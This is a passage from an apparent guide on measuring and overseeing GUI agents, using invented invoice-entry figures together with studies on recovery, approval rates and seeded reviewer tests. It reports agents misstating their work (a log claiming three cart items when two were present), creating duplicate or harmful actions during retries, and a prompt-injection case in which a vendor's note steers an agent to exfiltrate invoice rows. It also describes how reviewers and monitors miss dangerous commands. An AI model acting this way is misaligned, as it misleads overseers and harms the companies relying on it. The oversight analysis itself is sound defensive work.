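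Restoring last night's backup to correct the invoices would also delete everything that staff and the agent have entered correctly since then. In tests on text files, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy wiped out changes that another person had made after the agent's edit. Restoring only if the file had not changed since that edit avoided this. The company should likewise correct only the tax field on each wrong invoice, and only if the field still contains the agent's value, because a colleague may have fixed it already.

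The test set should consist of invoices with known answers, entered into a copy of the accounting software that has the new page. Five invoices that need a tax rate would almost certainly reveal a repair that failed completely, but ruling out a milder failure takes more. If 50 uses produce no errors, the failure rate is probably below 6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 test invoices, or about 72 minutes at the agent's normal speed. A company in a hurry can run 50 and use a longer hold for the rest of the day.

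### Which step an agent should return to

An agent also repairs many errors itself, before any alarm sounds. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, studied how well agents can return to the state they were in before an error. Their method has three stages:

- They collected successful runs on OSWorld and a similar Windows benchmark, replayed each run's actions three times, and kept the runs that succeeded every time.
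- They picked a step in each run as the target, and had an agent deliberately go off course from there, usually for one step in the short test or up to five in the long one.
- They let the agent try to return, then replayed the remaining actions of the original run. A recovery counted only if the screen matched the target and the replayed actions still completed the task.

The replay matters because two screens can look identical but have different underlying settings. However, an agent that corrects a mistake by moving forward, without returning to the earlier screen, still fails the test.

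In a separate experiment, Bang and colleagues tested which step to return to after a failure. They took 83 failed runs of EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, and restarted each from four points, with five attempts from each point: the beginning, the step just before the error, a random earlier step, and a step chosen by another model. The agent succeeded more often from each of the three later points than from the beginning, but this advantage shrank as it got more attempts.

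These restarts were ideal because the researchers reset the computer and replayed the earlier actions. Agents rarely managed to return by themselves. When they carried on with the task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got back to the target in 27% of cases with up to two steps, but in only 6% with up to ten. GPT-5.4 fell from 18% to 5%, and EvoCUA-32B never exceeded 2%. Explicit instructions to return to the target raised success by about 18 percentage points on average. The gains were much smaller for models trained extensively on completing tasks, perhaps because that training rarely involves going back.

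The researchers then added explicit recovery to whole OSWorld tasks. Another model watched for errors, chose a step to return to, and triggered the recovery.

| Model | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |

Bang and colleagues conclude that recovery helps when it is accurate and does harm when it is weak. Their results fit that conclusion, but each figure comes from two runs, and the reported variation was about as large as the changes or larger. In one example of the harm, a terminal window covered the screen after a failed recovery, but the agent acted as if the font menu were still open.

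In data entry, the step just before the error is a good place to return to if the agent can confirm that it has got there. Otherwise it can discard the invoice and start again with a blank form, which takes at most ten clicks. Discarding it is safe only if it hasn't been saved.

### When recovery adds an error

If an agent repeats a save that had already worked, the company may pay the same invoice twice.

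In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured this kind of damage in agents that control simulated apps by writing code. An agent might write a block of code that adds an item to a cart, creates an address and places an order. If placing the order fails, the cart and address changes have already taken effect, but the agent often rewrites the block and runs all three actions again.

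In 30 of 143 examined cases where a block had failed partway through, the agent's later actions did harm that remained at the end of the run. Weighted to represent all such failures in the data, the rate is about one in four, with a plausible range of 16% to 34%. Twenty of the 30 cases involved duplicates. In four, the agent deleted something it should have kept, and in six it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Most of the agents used older models and nearly all the cases came from one shopping app, so the rate for a GUI agent could be quite different.

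A rule that looked for repeated actions found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm, because a wrong deletion or a wrong order can happen without any repetition.

A common safeguard against duplicates is to give each operation an identifier and refuse a second operation with the same one. In a small trial, this failed when the model supplied the identifiers, because it generated a new one for each retry. Identifying operations by their content would have worked better, matching all the harmful actions in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, but it would also have matched actions the task required, such as putting a product back in the cart after clearing it.

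Invoices are easier to protect because the supplier gives each one a number. A rule outside the agent can reject a second invoice with the same supplier and number, and the agent can search the ledger for that number before it retries a save. The rule will miss a duplicate if the agent misreads the number on one of its attempts, so the company should also look for invoices with the same supplier, date and amount. If the agent creates a duplicate, a person should remove it, because an agent that can delete invoices might delete the original or both copies.

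## What approval rates show, and what they miss

Many agents pause before an action and ask a person to approve it. The approval rate is the share of proposed actions that people allow. It is easy to calculate because the software already logs every answer, but a high rate can be mistaken for proof that the agent works well. If people at the invented company had been asked to approve each click in advance, the approval rate would probably have stayed the same after the redesign, while 240 wrong tax rates a day went into the ledger.

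### What the approval rate counts

An approval prompt describes the agent's next action, and the reviewer allows or rejects that action. Some products request approval only occasionally. In Microsoft's prerelease documentation, for example, a computer-use agent contacts a named person when it needs confirmation or more information.

approval rate = actions approved ÷ actions shown to a reviewer

The approval rate should exclude automatic approvals, where a setting, a rule or another model lets an action through without asking anyone. If an agent proposes 20,000 actions, 10,000 go through automatically, and reviewers reject 300 of the rest, the approval rate is 97%. Counting the automatic approvals would raise it to 98.5%, so a team that counted them could improve its approval rate just by asking people less often.

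The log should also keep a separate record of interruptions, when a person stops an agent that is already working. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of work steps for new users to about 9% for experienced ones. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

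Interruption and rejection counts are poor measures of errors. Some users interrupted Claude Code because it was slow, and others because they already had enough help to carry on alone. A reviewer may reject a harmless action out of preference, and one bad idea can lead to several rejections. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several requests, but the agent continued using another approach.

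### Approval comes before the click

A reviewer judges a proposal, such as "choose 20% in the tax list". A misclick happens later, when the tool carries out the proposal. On the redesigned form, the agent still proposes the correct tax rate on all 400 invoices that need one. The reviewer correctly approves every proposal, but 240 of the clicks land on the wrong option.

Adding a picture to the prompt would help more than adding the coordinates, since few people can tell what lies at (640, 410). *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a system in which a model checks a GUI agent's actions. The model receives the screenshot the agent used, the current screen with a red circle where the agent is about to act, and a close-up of that point. It checks whether the target is still there and, after the action, whether the agent hit a different element. A human reviewer could use the same pictures,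 and would need the close-up because the rows of the tax list are so small. The circle must show where the tool will actually click after converting the coordinates, or the reviewer won't be able to see a scaling fault.

Waiting for approval can even cause misclicks, because the screen may change in the meantime. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four designs of approval prompt in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, and reviewers took a median of 16.3 seconds to answer the simplest one. Adding that to the 6.5 seconds Xu measured between screenshot and action makes a gap of about 23 seconds. A reminder window that appears at random once every ten minutes would then fall inside 3.8% of the gaps instead of 1.1%. The tool should therefore compare the screen again after the reviewer answers, not just before the prompt appears.

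The approved action can differ from the executed one for other reasons too. Hossain and colleagues recommend that the prompt show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a trusted record instead of the agent's own description. They also recommend that the software check again if any of these change after the review. Even from an exact prompt, a reviewer may learn little about the action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

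### How carefully people review

The largest published figures on approval come from Anthropic, for Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. When Claude Code presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time. People evidently do push back when they have something substantial to read, though a rejected plan may have been workable but not what the user wanted.

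A 97% approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were safe, so Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous one. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

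This is strong evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a stream of routine prompts, but the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Anthropic published them in support of making "auto mode", in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, the default. The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts before seeing theirs may have clicked quickly from the start.

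A dangerous command also differs from a misclick. Anyone who read the prompt could see the command, whereas the prompt for a misclick normally describes a correct action, so 13.6% is probably too generous for misclicks.

Independent research has found similar behavior. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

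Replacing the person with a model solves the problem of fatigue. Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, and its rate did not fall during long sessions. In the earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. But the reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not what the tools return, which for a GUI agent would include the screenshots. Given the call "click (640, 410)", such a reviewer could not determine which tax rate was at that position.

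### The approval-rate formula

Three quantities determine the approval rate:

- *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject.
- *f* is the share of right proposals that reviewers reject.

Reviewers reject *p* × *d* of all proposals correctly and (1 − *p*) × *f* by mistake, so:

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

This is the equation for the imperfect verifier again, with *d* as the reviewer's sensitivity and *f* as 1 minus the specificity. Rearranging it gives an approval rate of 1 − *f* − *p* × (*d* − *f*), so a rise in errors lowers the approval rate only in proportion to *d* − *f*. If reviewers reject right and wrong proposals equally often, the approval rate contains no information about the agent's errors.

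For the invented company, suppose the reviewers could somehow see every misclick coming, so that *p* rises from 1% to 2.18% after the redesign. Suppose also that they reject 13.6% of the wrong clicks, like Anthropic's testers, and 3% of the right ones. The 3% is Claude Code's overall rejection rate, which is a reasonable stand-in for *f* if nearly all of its prompts are harmless. Then:

- before the redesign, 1 − (0.01 × 0.136 + 0.99 × 0.03) = 96.89%
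- after it, 1 − (0.0218 × 0.136 + 0.9782 × 0.03) = 96.77%

The misclick rate has more than doubled, while the approval rate has fallen by an eighth of a percentage point. The company would need roughly 300,000 reviewed actions from before the redesign and as many from after it to detect the change in the approval rate, compared with about 1,800 clicks from each period to detect the change in the misclick rate. Both figures assume independent clicks and a test with 5% significance and 80% power, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed and detects a change of the given size 80% of the time.

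At 20,000 clicks a day, the agent takes 15 working days to make 300,000 clicks, and would enter about 3,600 wrong tax rates in that time. It makes 1,800 clicks in about 43 minutes.

The table repeats the calculation for other reviewers. Two rows use results from Hossain and colleagues, whose 80 participants each judged 12 proposals. With the conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe proposals and 91.7% of harmless ones. The other design, a "ledger", restated the user's original instruction and linked the proposed action to the steps that led to it.

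| Reviewer | *d* | *f* | Approval rate before | After | Actions needed in each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, whole study | 13.6% | 3% | 96.89% | 96.77% | About 300,000 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 5% | 3% | 96.98% | 96.96% | About 8 million |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 91.30% | 90.87% | About 68,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 85.22% | 84.49% | About 38,000 |
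| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 0% | 99.00% | 97.82% | About 1,800 |

If reviewers were perfect, the approval rate would be 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong, and it would track errors as closely as the misclick rate does. Real reviewers are far from perfect. Even with the ledger, most of their rejections would be mistakes, because only 1% or 2% of proposals are wrong.

Replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would also lower the approval rate from 91.3% to 85.2% without any change in the agent. This 6.1-point drop is 14 times as large as the drop the redesign caused under the conventional prompt. A manager who watched only the approval rate would conclude that the agent had become much worse, when in fact the reviewers had become better at finding its mistakes.

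Working backwards from an approval rate is no easier, because one known number can't determine three unknown ones. An approval rate of 97% fits an agent that is wrong 3% of the time with reviewers who reject every error and nothing else, but it also fits an agent that is wrong 20% of the time with reviewers who reject 3% of proposals at random. The rise in Claude Code's approval rate from 93% to 97% is similarly ambiguous. The agent may have improved, its users may have become less attentive, or the mix of commands that still needed approval may have changed.

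### People supervising GUI agents

Studies with GUI agents have mostly been small, but they show people relying on an agent's account of its work even when it doesn't match what's on the screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a browser agent that asks for approval before irreversible actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

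In one task, a participant ordered a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six participants' runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six noticed.

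In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Several who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a sensible list of steps, such as "Open the tax list, choose 20%, save", is weak evidence that each step went well.

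For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. The reported averages imply that participants found 13 of 24 wrong answers with the new display, the same as with the old one. They found errors faster with the new display, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6 with the old display.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategy had a clearer effect on how often people encountered a problematic action than on whether they corrected it once it was visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve interventions as much. Together with the 39% of plans that Claude Code users rejected, this suggests that reviewing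 the plan carefully will help an operator more than responding to a prompt before every step. In data entry, where the plan is the same for each invoice, one review can cover thousands of records.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who could watch, approve or veto an agent's actions on manipulative interfaces. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, this oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

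### Where approval is the better safeguard

Some of the worst things a GUI agent can do involve no misclick. For example, it may click the button it intended to click and pay an invoice that the company disputes. This doesn't raise the misclick rate, and a check of the saved record against the invoice would pass. A person who knows about the dispute can stop the payment.

Agents don't always stop themselves before a harmful action. *SEAM* (2026) tested them on tasks in which a fact about a person made the final confirmation harmful. When asked just before confirming, agents said they should stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the fact was in the record they were viewing, but in only 2% to 14% if they had read it in an email several screens earlier. Asking them reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points overall.

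Human reviewers also have difficulty when a decision depends on facts from earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an external auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer who is shown only this step has no reason to refuse.

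Participants approved far fewer unsafe proposals when they saw more of the history. They approved 55.0% with the conventional prompt, 43.3% when it included the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's instruction and a log of earlier events. With the ledger, which organised the same facts as the log, the rate was 24.2%, but this further drop could be due to chance. Half of the proposals in the study were malicious, a far higher proportion than a reviewer would see at work. If 99 of 100 proposals had been fine, participants might well have caught a smaller share of the unsafe ones.

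Approval also assigns responsibility. When a payment goes wrong, the company can find out who approved it and what they saw, and somebody has the authority to refuse the next one. This works only if the reviewer had a fair chance of spotting the problem. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) warns that people who must supervise agents without the authority or resources to do it well risk becoming "liability sponges". An accounts clerk who approves a correct proposal to choose 20% should not be blamed when the agent misclicks and selects 5%.

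### Measuring reviewers with seeded tests

A seeded test places a proposal known to be bad among the real ones and records whether the reviewer rejects it. The share rejected estimates *d*. Airports use the same idea in threat image projection, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to test whether the screener reports them. Anthropic's study of paid testers was a large seeded test.

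For the invoice agent, a seed could be a proposal to choose 5% for an invoice marked 20%, or to enter a supplier's invoice a second time. To test whether reviewers can spot a misclick before it happens, the prompt could read "choose 20%" while the red circle sits on the row for 5%. The software must never carry out a seeded proposal, even if the reviewer approves it. It should also leave the seeds out of the ordinary approval rate.

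If five reviewers each see 200 prompts a day and one prompt in 50 is a seed, the company collects 100 results in a working week. If the reviewers catch 14 of the seeds, *d* is probably between 8% and 22%. That estimate is precise enough to distinguish poor reviewing from good, but not to compare individual reviewers.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, offer some guidance on how to run such tests. They had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made a deliberate mistake. When the mistake passed the supplied checks, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. Several of their other results bear on seeded tests:

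- The share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. A company should therefore report *d* separately for each kind of seed, because an average over easy and hard ones means little.
- In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the mistake, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers how sure they are can't replace the test.
- Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that alertness fades quickly. A seed that follows a known failure will probably make reviewers look better than they are.
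- The share fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Practice may explain some of this, but telling reviewers afterwards which seeds they missed seems worth doing.

Once the company knows *d* and *f*, it can in principle estimate the share of wrong proposals by correcting the rejection rate, just as it corrects the verifier's flags. But with reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in *f* could nearly double an estimate of 1%. A seeded test is mainly useful for checking whether the reviewers are an effective safeguard, and whether a new prompt design or a shorter shift has made them more effective.

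### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (text reproduced by activeMind.legal). Their other duties include monitoring the system's operation, keeping logs for at least six months, and informing providers and authorities of risks and incidents, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

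These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent that only enters supplier invoices is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that screens job applications through a recruitment portal could be.

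Neither article requires a particular approval rate or misclick rate. But if a company has to show effective oversight, a 97% approval rate alone would be weak evidence, because inattentive reviewers would also produce that figure. Results from seeded tests would be better evidence. The duty to monitor operation is separate from the duty to assign human oversight, and action logs with an error rate for each element are a good way to meet it. If those logs include screenshots, deleting them after a few weeks would be too soon.

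### Using both measures

The times and costs below assume the invented company's 20,000 clicks a day.

| | Misclick rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Did the click land on the target the agent meant? | Did a person accept what the agent proposed? |
| Timing | After the click, so it can't prevent the first error, but an alarm can follow within minutes | Before the action, so a rejection can prevent it, but a change in the rate takes weeks to show |
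| Cost | Detailed logs, a verifier and a regular audit of sampled clicks | About 91 hours of reviewing a day, at 16.3 seconds a click |
| Blind spots | Wrong choices, and accurate clicks that nobody wanted | Misclicks after approval, automatic approvals, and whatever the reviewer overlooks |
| What else can change it | Verifier errors, or a different mix of pages | Tired reviewers, a new prompt design, or new rules for automatic approval |
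| How to check it | Audit a random sample of clicks | Run seeded tests |

Reviewing every click would take more than 11 people working full time, and the company could enter the invoices by hand for less. The reviewers would probably also get worse at reviewing. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that too many requests can reduce safety because reviewers tire. It is better to require approval only for high-impact actions and to log low-risk navigation for later checks, as *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests. For the invoice agent, that means monitoring routine clicks with a CUSUM chart for each element, and having a person approve payments and changes to a supplier's bank details.

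The company should also move the approval to a point where the reviewer can see the result. If the agent fills in the form and saves a draft, the prompt can show the tax rate read back from the draft beside the original invoice. Any misclick will already have happened, so a reviewer who looks can see "5%" next to an invoice that shows 20%. At the 33.2 seconds that participants took with the ledger, reviewing all 2,000 drafts would still take 18 hours a day, so the company could realistically review only some of them this way.

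The verifier's flags can determine which drafts people review. It flags 536 clicks a day before the redesign (26% of them misclicks) and 696 a day afterwards (44%). If people reviewed only the results of flagged clicks, and did as well as Hossain and colleagues' participants did with the conventional prompt, their approval rate would fall from 82% to 76% after the redesign. Detecting that drop would take about 620 reviews in each period, instead of 68,000. That is roughly a day's flags, or about three hours of work. Reviewers may also stay more alert when a quarter of what they see is wrong. They should also review a random sample of unflagged drafts, to catch errors the verifier can't detect.

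Comparing the two rates helps locate a fault. If the misclick rate rises while the approval rate for proposals holds steady, the agent is still proposing the right actions, and the company should check the page, the tool and the model's grounding. If the approval rate falls while the misclick rate holds steady, either the proposals have become worse or the reviewers have become stricter. A seeded test can distinguish between these. If reviewers catch the same share of seeds as before and reject no more of the good proposals, the agent has probably started misreading invoices.
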